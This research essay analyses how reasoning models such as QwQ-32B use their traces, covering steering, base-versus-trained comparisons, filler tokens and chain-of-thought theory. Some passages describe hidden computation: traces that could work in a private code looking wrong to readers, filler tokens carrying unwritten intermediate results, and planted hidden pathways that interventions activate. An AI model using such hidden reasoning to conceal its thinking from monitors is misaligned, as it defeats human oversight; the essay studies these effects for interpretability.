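The positive steering experiment measures the benefit of getting refined encodings early, because the model refines its encodings even without steering. An unsteered trace reaches by about 7,000 tokens the encodings that a steered trace receives at about 2,000. The small gains from steering therefore don't refute the hypothesis or show that re-encoding matters little.

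To put this more exactly, let A(t) be the model's accuracy if the refined encodings become available at token t. The contribution of re-encoding is

A(7,000) − A(never)

whereas positive steering estimates, at best,

A(2,000) − A(7,000)

Suppose the model normally solves 25 percent of puzzles and solves 27 percent with early encodings. Re-encoding contributes 20 points if the model would solve 5 percent without refinement, but only one point if it would solve 24 percent. The steering experiment yields a two-point gain in both cases.

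A head start should also save tokens. Successful traces typically end close to the cutoff, so reaching the useful encodings several thousand tokens earlier might let the model finish some puzzles before the cutoff that it otherwise wouldn't. Steered traces should be shorter on puzzles the model solves with or without steering, so trace length could reveal a head start even if accuracy doesn't improve.

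The method may understate even the head start, for several reasons. The researchers edited one layer at a time, for about 1,000 tokens, using vectors averaged over many situations. They also had to guard against the software recomputing stored states without the edit. Models may also correct for steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic and found that it sometimes interrupted itself and returned to the question while the steering was still active. They warn that the same tendency could weaken helpful steering. But they saw explicit recoveries in only 3.8 percent of cases, so such resistance is unlikely to hide a large benefit.

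The head-start argument explains why re-encoding could be important despite the small gains, but it provides no evidence that re-encoding is important. Negative steering comes closer to the right comparison, but it too covers only an early part of the reasoning. After token 4,000, the model still has more than 10,000 tokens in which to rebuild what the researchers removed.

### What a full test would need

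The simplest improvement would be to run each puzzle more times. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that a single chain of thought is not enough to support causal claims about a reasoning model, and recommends sampling many continuations from the same point. For the block puzzle, an experimenter could take one 2,500-token opening and sample 20 endings with steering and 20 without. This would estimate the probability of success on each puzzle and avoid the loops that greedy decoding can cause. The standard errors in the steering results are about one point. Halving them would take about four times as many runs if they come from noise within namings. If the effect of steering differs between namings, it would also take more namings.

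The experimenter would have to choose the layer and strength on separate puzzles and leave the tested naming out of the cross-naming average. Each control vector would need the same length as the vector it is compared with. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and calls for tests against explicit alternatives. One alternative is that any vector from late in a successful trace would help, regardless of which word it came from. Adding a late vector for "Block" or "goal" to the action words would test this. Another is that the vectors supply only grammar, in which case the vector for putting down would help "attack" as much as the vector for picking up.

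An edit can also produce the right answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions, including simple patches based on differences of averages, push hidden states outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the deviation, but "pernicious", in their term, if the deviation activates such a pathway. One of their reasons for concern is that some patching experiments multiply values by as much as 15, which is comparable to the factors of 10 and 20 in the symbolic patches.

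To test whether such cases can be detected, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. These were inactive on the test prompts, but an intervention could activate them. Two common measures of how far an edited state lies from natural ones were poor at identifying the successes that depended on a planted pathway, with scores from 0.21 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. Restoring the hidden state's original length, as positive steering does, is therefore a weak safeguard.

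A better check looks at the layers after the edit. Liu and Chen forced each later unit to stay within its range in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. This worked well when individual units had left their normal range, but not reliably when only the combination of their values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on units outside their range. The figure was about 30 percent for one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, which is from the model family Qwen used to build QwQ-32B. Those interventions came from a method that searches for an effective direction while avoiding the one the model normally uses. Averages like those used for QwQ-32B involve no such search, so the risk is probably lower for positive steering at modest strength than for the symbolic patches.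 The check would need adapting for planning traces, which contain thousands of small decisions rather than the grammar task's one.

The most direct experiment would prevent re-encoding for the whole trace. At every mention of "attack" after token 2,000, the experimenter would replace only the action-specific part of its hidden state with the value it had at 2,000 tokens. A control run would do the same to words that have no role in the rules. The drop in accuracy beyond the control's would estimate A(7,000) − A(never), the quantity the hypothesis is about. This estimate could be too low, since the model might also store an action's role on neighbouring words, such as the block names that follow the verb. If the drop were small, the experimenter would have to freeze the representations of those words too before concluding that re-encoding contributes little.

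## Does the difference lie in the trained weights or in the text the model writes?

A model that solves almost none of these puzzles can develop encodings similar to QwQ-32B's, so the encodings wouldn't explain why QwQ-32B beats other models, even if freezing its encoding of "attack" made it fail many puzzles it otherwise solves. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran QwQ-32B's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, over traces that QwQ-32B had written. The base model's encodings of the actions converged across namings in much the same way, but slightly more slowly. The researchers suspect the lag arises because the traces are unnatural text for a base model. They found a similar small lag in the base version of Seed-OSS-36B compared with its instruction-tuned version.

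They conclude that language models in general can adapt this way, and that reasoning models differ in producing the long context this adaptation needs. Their token counts fit this view, since the base model's own attempts at the mystery puzzles end long before about 7,000 tokens, the point where QwQ-32B's encodings level off. Nobody has checked what would happen if the base model kept writing, and 7,000 tokens of its own text might not help it encode what "attack" does.

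The comparison is strong evidence against the simplest version of the fourth claim, in which reasoning training gives a model the capacity to re-encode words. A weaker version remains possible, in which training changes what the model writes, the text changes the encodings, and the changed encodings improve the answers. Re-encoding would then still be part of the explanation, but the difference between the two models would start with the text.

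### One text, two models

Both models processed the same text, with the same sentence frames and the same number of mentions of each action, so any convergence caused by these surface features would appear in both. The result could therefore mean that any large language model infers the actions' roles from a good trace, or that the measurement mostly reflects the trace. Running a much weaker model over the same text would help distinguish these explanations. If a model too small to plan even with ordinary names produced the same curve, the curve would be weak evidence of understanding.

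The published curves also seem to compare namings within each model. If so, they show that each model's encodings converge, but not that the two models use the same vectors. QwQ-32B and its base model share an architecture, so researchers could compare their vectors for "attack" directly.

Convergence also doesn't show that the base model can use its encodings. In Lepori and colleagues' terms, the encodings could be deployable in QwQ-32B but inert in Qwen2.5-32B. The attempt to steer the base model can't settle this, because it broke down on such long texts. A less demanding test would cut QwQ-32B's traces at 7,000 tokens, add a request for a plan, and have each model answer briefly. If the base model did as well as QwQ-32B, its weights would be sufficient given the right text.

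### The answer before and during the trace

In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of weights and text more systematically, though on different tasks. They compared seven models from the Qwen2.5-7B family: two pretrained models (one general, one specialised in mathematics), two instruction-tuned models and three reasoning models. Two of the reasoning models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and the third was trained only with reinforcement learning.

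The tests included zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house, and MuseD, which requires chains of syllogisms. They also included mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and, as a control, factual questions from HaluEval that need little reasoning. Each of these four tasks had true-false and multiple-choice versions, and the two logic tasks each had three levels of difficulty, for a total of 16 tests.

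For each test, the researchers trained a probe to predict the correct answer from the last token's hidden state in the final layer. A single puzzle can have many questions, such as whether Alice lives in House 1, so they added the question in special tokens and trained the vectors for these tokens along with the classifier. They also allowed small changes to the model's input vectors. This makes the probe more powerful than a plain linear one, so they also tested it on a network with random weights. On the hardest multiple-choice zebra puzzles, the probe scored 25 percent on the random network and 37 percent on the base model, while always choosing the most common answer scored 22 percent.

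Zhang and colleagues conclude that the probe can't solve the tasks by itself. That holds for most of the tests, but not for multiple-choice MuseD. There the probe scored 35 to 57 percent on the random network, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so the probe itself evidently contributes to the scores on those tests.

The researchers first applied the probe before the model had written anything. The table shows the largest improvement over the base model by any of the other six models, in percentage points.

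| Test | Gain in probe accuracy | Gain in accuracy of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra, true-false, hard | 2.05 | 30.05 |
| Zebra, multiple choice, medium | 1.60 | 33.20 |
| MuseD, true-false, hard | 3.56 | 19.96 |
| MATH, true-false | 10.75 | 49.05 |
| MATH, multiple choice | 12.05 | 54.25 |
| HaluEval, multiple choice | 4.22 | 32.15 |

In 13 of the 16 tests, probe accuracy rose by less than 5 points, and in all 16 it rose by less than a quarter as much as the accuracy of written answers. Further training therefore adds little to what a model has worked out by the time it finishes reading the question. Most of the improvement must come later, either in the reasoning or in how the model turns that reasoning into an answer.

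The right-hand column probably overstates the improvement in reasoning. Written answers to HaluEval's multiple-choice questions improved by 32 points, although those questions need little reasoning. Some of that gain may come from learning to follow instructions and give answers in the requested form. The probe doesn't have to do either, and it is trained on up to 20,000 labelled examples. These differences may help explain why, in 10 of the 16 tests, the probe was more accurate before the trace than the written answers were after it.

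To track probe accuracy during reasoning, Zhang and colleagues gave the probe longer and longer portions of each trace, up to 5,120 tokens of context. On zebra puzzles and MATH, accuracy rose along the trace, especially for the two distilled reasoning models. On HaluEval, it stayed roughly level. On MuseD, where the probe was nearly perfect at the start, accuracy fell, especially for the strong reasoning models.

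The final hidden states also matched the models' eventual answers much better. Before the trace, the probe's confidence in the correct answer barely predicted whether the model would get the question right, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61 on the reasoning tasks (guessing gives 0.5). After the trace, it scored between 0.62 and 0.95. The models were evidently doing more than writing out a conclusion they had already reached.

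### Swapping the traces

In their most relevant experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the same instruction-tuned model its own traces, traces written by the base model, and traces written by a distilled reasoning model, then measured probe accuracy in each case. Accuracy varied with which model had written the traces. With the reasoning model's traces, the instruction-tuned model's accuracy was closer to the reasoning model's than to the accuracy it reached with its own traces. Even the base model reached higher probe accuracy with traces written by the full DeepSeek-R1 than with its own.

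Three controls produced no such improvement: rows of dots as long as the original trace, up to five repetitions of the problem, and a trace about an unrelated decryption task. The dots help test whether extra computation explains the improvement, though filler-token studies test this more directly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the text drives the change, while extra computation and differences between the models' weights contribute little. Their preprint calls meaning the "dominant" driver, but the abstract of *Reasoning as State Transition* on the conference website calls it the "key" driver. "Key" fits better because the swaps don't measure how much of the change each cause produces.

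Kharlapenko and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with its base model on the same text and found little difference. Zhang and colleagues found a large difference when they changed the text but used the same model.

### Is the probe reading the answer off the page?

A good trace for a zebra puzzle will eventually include a statement such as "Alice lives in House 1." When the probe's question about Alice and House 1 follows the trace, attention can bring that information into the last hidden state, where the probe can detect it. The probe could therefore succeed because the model looked up a sentence, even if the model had no better encoding of the puzzle. Zhang and colleagues report no control that removes stated answers from the traces.

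Simple copying could produce most of their results. Suppose that probe accuracy before the trace is p, that a share f of the traces state an answer before the cut-off, and that a share q of those answers are correct. If the probe adopts the stated answer whenever there is one, its new accuracy is

p′ = fq + (1 − f)p = p + f(q − p)

Accuracy rises if the stated answers are more reliable than the initial reading and falls if they are less reliable. On the hardest multiple-choice zebra puzzles, the base model's initial reading was 37 percent accurate. If 60 percent of traces stated an answer and 80 percent of those answers were right, accuracy would rise to 63 percent. On the hardest true-false MuseD questions, where the initial reading was 92 percent accurate, the same percentages would lower accuracy to 85 percent.

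Copying would also explain the results of the swaps. Probe accuracy would depend on which model wrote the trace, because that determines whether the stated answer is right. Dots, repeated problems and irrelevant traces contain no answer to copy. Copying fits less well with the final probe accuracy, which was generally higher than the accuracy of the model's written answers, even though the probe was given only the start of long traces. A probe that only copied the model's conclusions shouldn't be more accurate than those conclusions. However, the probe could learn from its labelled examples when a conclusion is likely to be wrong, and some correct written answers may have been marked wrong because of their format.

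To test this, researchers could cut each trace before the relevant answer first appears, or ask about a house the trace hasn't reached yet. They could also change "Alice" to "Bob" in the conclusion while leaving the argument intact. If the probe then output "Bob", it would be reading the conclusion.

For Mystery Blocksworld, the swaps support the claim that text can change hidden states, whatever the model's training, but they give less support to the claim that text changes how a model encodes the terms of a problem. Zhang and colleagues probed for the final answer at a single token, whereas the hypothesis is about how a model encodes "attack" wherever the word appears. A model's hidden states could represent the answer at the end of a trace even if the model had not re-encoded any word in the puzzle.

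### Does training draw out abilities that the base model already has?

If good text can help a base model so much, why doesn't the base model write it? The weights still matter if training only elicits existing abilities, but mainly because they determine which texts the model tends to write.

Evidence for this elicitation view comes from backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Ward and colleagues had a distilled reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, write traces, then ran its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on those traces. They averaged the base model's hidden states at layer 10 over a window about 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking, then subtracted the average over the traces as a whole. Adding the resulting vector to the reasoning model made it write words such as "Wait" much more often. The vector didn't directly raise the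 probability of those words, which suggests that it represents something more abstract.

Adding the same vector to the base model didn't cause backtracking, and neither did adding a similar vector (cosine similarity of about 0.74) made from the reasoning model's hidden states. The base model had the representation, but it caused backtracking only in the reasoning model. Ward and colleagues infer that training repurposes existing representations.

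The same could be true of "attack". Qwen2.5-32B may form a suitable encoding when it processes QwQ-32B's trace, yet lack the trained mechanism that turns the encoding into a plan. The trained weights would then matter even when both models process the same text. Ward and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof, however. They studied only one reasoning model, and the direction they found was often present without any backtracking.

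Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the elicitation view by trying to make base models behave like reasoning models. They sorted the sentences in reasoning traces into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. To do this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few learned features. For each category, they then trained a vector that steers the base model towards that kind of step.

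They then ran the two models side by side. Where both predicted the same next token, the combined system wrote that token. Where they disagreed, the reasoning model's hidden state determined which kind of step was due, the matching vector steered the base model, and the base model wrote the token. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

gap recovered = (combined accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning accuracy − base accuracy)

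Three of the nine reasoning models came from Qwen2.5-32B, so their training methods can be compared. The accuracies below are for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the last column gives the average gap recovered across three mathematics tests.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Combined | Reasoning | Gap recovered, MATH500 | Gap recovered, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
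| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 20% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 20% |

Across all nine pairs, the method recovered about 76 percent of the gap for models trained only by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11 percent for distilled models, but their results for all three tests average about 8.5 percent. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, whereas distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to capture what distillation changes.

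The elicitation view is thus weakest for QwQ-32B, the model that provides most of the evidence for re-encoding. Choosing the right kind of step may explain little of even the 20 percent recovered. When the researchers chose categories at random for two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the method still recovered 20 to 28 percent of the gap on two of the tests, compared with about 22 percent for QwQ-32B on the same tests with the proper categories.

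The high figures for reinforcement learning also need careful interpretation, because the combined system uses the reasoning model at every token. The reasoning model indicates where the base model is about to diverge and what kind of step should come next, and much of the skill in solving a problem may lie in those decisions. All the tests used ordinary mathematical language, and the system wrote at most 2,048 tokens per problem. The results therefore don't show whether a base model could learn, over 7,000 tokens, what "attack" means if something guided its reasoning.

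*I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025) also uses sparse autoencoders, and identifies reasoning-related features that are present only in reasoning models. This is evidence against a pure elicitation view, because it suggests that training creates new features rather than only making existing ones activate at the right time. It needn't contradict Ward and colleagues, since training could build a new feature that responds to an existing direction and starts backtracking.

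It is hard to show that the base model lacks a feature, though. Venhoff and colleagues cite a study in which large sparse autoencoders, trained on the same data from different random starting points, shared only about 30 percent of their features. A feature that one autoencoder finds in the reasoning model may therefore also exist in the base model, even if another autoencoder misses it there. Showing that training created the feature requires training the autoencoders several times and testing directly for the same direction in the base model. Even a new feature for reflection or checking wouldn't show that reasoning models encode the terms of a problem differently.

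### One attempt or hundreds

Another way to find out what a base model can do is to let it try many times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

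A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on how many attempts each is allowed. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time, while a trained model solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45 percent and the base model 10 percent. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

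Yue and colleagues found that, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The researchers suggest that the training makes successful reasoning paths more likely but adds no new ones.

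Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so the researchers read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 school mathematics problems that the base model solved less than 5 percent of the time. Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model is weaker. It includes a test of how much probability the base model assigns to the trained model's solutions, but that test covers only two competition problems.

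Distillation had a different effect. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given, so distillation seems to widen the range of problems a model can solve. Venhoff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a very different method.

Some later work questions whether reinforcement learning has to stay within the base model's range. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite studies that reach more optimistic conclusions by taking the reasoning into account when scoring answers, or by training for longer under careful control. They also explain why standard training might stall. A common method samples a group of attempts at each problem, gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0, and computes its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages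 or discourages it:

advantage = (r − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a 2 percent success rate, this happens in 85 percent of groups.

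Cai and colleagues' remedy is to find problems near the limit of what the model can solve in 256 attempts, show it worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then resume reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The limit can therefore move, but the worked solutions come from a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a teacher moves it. The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone could move it. Some of the starting models had already had instruction or reasoning training, so the comparison isn't always with what is strictly a base model.

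Neither side of this debate tested Mystery Blocksworld. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, had no successes there in 300 single attempts, but that result is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 1 percent. If every puzzle had a 1 percent chance of being solved per attempt, the model would solve 92 percent of them at least once in 256 attempts. The result is also compatible with the model solving none, however many attempts it gets. Sampling each puzzle repeatedly would give a better estimate. Because a short plan can be correct by luck, researchers would also need to read the successful traces and check whether the model had worked out what "attack" does.

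## Would extra computation or written notes explain the gain?

If the text of a trace matters more than the weights that process it, the text could help in two ways that don't require a new encoding of "attack". Each token gives the model another pass through its layers, and each can store a result for the model to read later. A row of dots provides the extra passes without the stored results, so the two can be tested separately.

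### How writing adds steps

All the models discussed here are transformers, in which each hidden state depends only on hidden states one layer below, at the same position or earlier ones. The longest chain of dependent steps between the question and the next token therefore has as many steps as the model has layers, which is 64 in QwQ-32B. A longer input lets the model do more computation in parallel within each layer, but doesn't lengthen the chain.

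Writing a token lengthens the chain of sequential computation. The model turns the top layer's output into a token, which enters the bottom layer on the next pass. That pass can therefore build on a result that took 64 layers to compute, and 100 written tokens allow a chain of about 6,400 layers.

Take the six-move solution from the prompt. A model that keeps notes could write down the position after every move:

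| Move | Stacks on the table (bottom to top) | In the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A–C, B | nothing |
| 1. feast C from A | A, B | C |
| 2. succumb C | A, B, C | nothing |
| 3. attack A | B, C | A |
| 4. overcome A from C | C–A, B | nothing |
| 5. attack B | C–A | B |
| 6. overcome B from A | C–A–B | nothing |

With notes, the model needs only the latest line and the next move to write the following line. Without notes, it has to get from the first line to the last in a single pass. If it works through the six moves in order, each update depends on the one before and may need several layers. Sixty-four layers are probably enough for six moves but not for six hundred.

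This puzzle has a shortcut, however. Each action makes certain fixed facts true and others false, so the model can tell whether a fact holds at the end by finding the last move that changed it. Block C stopped being clear at move 1, became clear again at move 2, and stopped being clear at move 4, when A landed on it. No later move changed this, so C isn't clear at the end. Attention could look up every fact this way at once, in a few layers. The shortcut would fail if the moves referred to positions ("take the top block off the left-hand stack"), because the block that each move affects would then depend on all the moves before it.

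Keeping track of a given list of moves in Mystery Blocksworld therefore needs fewer notes than the argument about depth implies. This conclusion doesn't extend to finding the list, because the model can't look up moves it hasn't chosen yet.

### What the theory proves

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, made the argument about depth precise. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model may write before answering. CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve within this limit. TIME and SPACE are the sets that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can solve within a given number of steps or a given amount of memory. Ignoring constant factors, the main theorem is

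TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

On the left, t written tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a computer. On the right, a transformer that writes t tokens can solve nothing that is beyond a computer with about t cells of memory. A second upper bound limits it to what a computer can do in roughly t² + n² steps. The power of a transformer therefore depends on how much it may write:

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
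|---|---|
| None | Only problems within TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most those solvable with about log n cells of memory |
| In proportion to n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results about what transformers can do apply to an idealised model in which each attention head weights the tokens it selects equally and can't attend to the current token, each layer can normalise a chosen part of its input, and numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The claim that transformers gain power from written notes that grow linearly with the input, compared with no notes, also depends on two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, being different. Most theorists believe they are, but nobody has proved it.

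The theorem is about whether suitable weights exist, not whether training would find them. It also concerns inputs of unlimited length, whereas a four-block puzzle has only 125 possible positions (73 with an empty hand and 52 with a block in it). So we can't infer from it whether a 64-layer model needs notes for puzzles of this size.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that in the proofs the generated tokens record the simulated machine's state and the contents of its tape, and the model works out each step from this record. A row of dots fixed in advance records nothing, so it can't carry results from the top layer back to the bottom. The dots add parallel computation but don't let the model perform more steps in sequence. For long serial problems, the theory therefore suggests that notes help more than extra computation alone.

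### Text as the state of a computation

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, propose that a reasoning trace is best understood as a record of where a computation has got to. They compare the model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds, and who can add only one word in each interval. If S(k) is the text after k rounds and M is the model, then

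S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. The text has to contain whatever the next round needs. It doesn't have to contain the calculations behind it, and its use to the model can differ from its meaning to a reader.

Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number is calculated from the earlier ones. A program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would look wrong to anyone who didn't know the code, but the program would work just as well. The example shows that a trace could work in a private code, but it isn't evidence that QwQ-32B's traces do.

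The same view implies a limit on what re-encoding can contribute. A model caches earlier hidden states to avoid recomputing them, but as Levy and colleagues point out, the cache contains no information that the model couldn't recreate from the text. The same is therefore true of any in-context representation.

The encoding may still be useful, since a model can act on text only by computing hidden states from it. Its usefulness depends on whether the model uses the hidden states at the word "attack" to compute the answer, or uses the text in some other way.

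### Rows of dots

Early experiments suggested that meaningless tokens don't help ordinary models. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026), Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with dots in 2023 and saw no benefit. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers can learn to use such filler, but only after special training on reasoning steps that can run in parallel.

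Some large models now benefit without this training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models that had to answer immediately. Before each answer they inserted a fixed sequence such as the numbers from 1 to 100, which was the same for every question. The prompts included ten solved examples, and each task had 1,000 problems. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

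| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The arithmetic problems chained five to seven operations, and the multiplication problems used four-digit numbers. The largest reported gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable because the model often wrote out its reasoning despite the instructions. The researchers discarded those answers, which probably left the easier problems. The smaller differences are also less certain than the published margins suggest. These margins are described as 95 percent intervals, but 1.6 points at 46 percent accuracy on 1,000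 problems is only one standard error.

The type of filler also mattered. On a third task, counting the variables in a piece of code, a list of animals helped Qwen3-235B more than the Fibonacci numbers did. A linear probe on the average hidden state over the animal names predicted the right answer up to 70 percent of the time. It never exceeded 57 percent with Fibonacci numbers or no filler, and guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Information about the problem thus accumulates at positions whose words are unrelated to the problem, though the probe can't show whether the model uses that information.

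In one setting, the benefit of filler didn't come from working on the question. When Qwen3-235B had no solved examples, counting filler raised its multiplication accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 percent, and accuracy was still 60.7 percent when the filler was blocked from attending to any earlier text. These gains are less than two standard errors if we treat the runs as independent, but the log-probability of the correct answer also rose about as much with the block (0.64) as without it (0.63). The filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, so even a real gain from filler isn't always due to extra computation.

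Brauer and colleagues found clearer signs of computation in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. They also converted the hidden states at the filler positions directly into words. For questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

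They then replaced the filler's cached states in one problem with those from another. On questions that added a number to a single fact, this moved the other problem's answer from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. The dots were identical in both runs, so the difference lay entirely in the hidden states. A model can evidently compute and use intermediate results without writing them down.

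The comparison with written reasoning, however, shows why filler dots are a poor substitute for it. With dots, the intermediate values of the equations formed across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value formed just before the model wrote it, and the model could then start afresh from the written value, as the theory predicts.

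Other tests found no benefit from filler. *Think Fast* (2026), which pooled results from many benchmarks, found that filler had practically no effect, while repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models moderately. Repetition may help because each word in the second copy can attend to the whole question, whereas each word in the first copy can attend only to what came before it. If so, re-encoding the question helps even without any reasoning. However, in the trace-swap experiments of Zhang and colleagues, neither repeating the problem nor adding filler dots helped.

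These results conflict less than they seem to, because the gains come mostly from short problems that a large model can almost solve in one pass, while the 2023 experiments tested whether dots could replace a whole chain of thought. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, the gains levelled off and then shrank when the filler became very long, and Baherwani and colleagues note that filler helps much less than written reasoning on the same problems. None of these studies used Mystery Blocksworld. A direct test would give QwQ-32B the puzzle followed by dots instead of a trace. On this evidence, dots are unlikely to replace 16,000 tokens of text.

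### Wrong, shuffled and missing steps

If extra computation isn't enough, the content of the trace must matter, but it may not have to be correct. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with half a billion parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training data included traces of A*, a standard search algorithm, which list each square the algorithm considers and its estimated cost. For some models, they swapped the traces between mazes, so each maze's solution came after the trace of a search through a different maze.

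Models trained on swapped traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones, and better on types of maze missing from the training data. Both did much better than models trained on solutions alone. Even models trained on correct traces often wrote an invalid trace before a correct path, and reinforcement learning improved the paths without making the traces more valid. *Position* (2025) describes a similar result for question answering: fine-tuning on incorrect steps with correct answers worked better than fine-tuning on correct steps.

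These results show that a model can benefit from producing a trace whose apparent meaning is wrong, but not that a model trained on meaningful traces ignores their meaning. The maze models learned from scratch, with no prior knowledge of language, so they could learn to use the tokens in any way that reduced their errors. QwQ-32B starts from a model that has learned what English sentences mean, and its traces contain rules and positions that it needs later. To find out whether it relies on these written rules and positions, researchers have to change the traces after training.

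In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 large models and checked whether the answer changed. On school mathematics problems, deletion changed the answer 91 percent of the time for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, 9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 1 percent for Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5 solved only 2 percent of the problems without reasoning and 96 percent with it, so it needed a reasoning trace but almost never any particular sentence in it.

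The simplest explanation for low scores is that the traces are repetitive. Two independent routes to the answer would be enough, because deleting a sentence from one would leave the other intact. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation for models with very low scores. They argue that if a trace contains k independent routes, deleting a sentence should change the answer at most 1/k of the time, so GPT-5.4's rate of 0.1 percent on a sentiment task would imply at least 1,000 routes. But under their premise, that rate implies at most 1,000 routes. In Mystery Blocksworld, deleting one line about "attack" would likewise prove little if the model has restated the rule elsewhere.

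The high scores may also be unreliable. On the sentiment task, which has two possible answers, o4-mini gave its original answer only 1.6 percent of the time when it had a single sentence of the trace. Guessing would match that answer about half the time, so many of the altered runs may have produced no readable answer, and the researchers may have counted these as changes.

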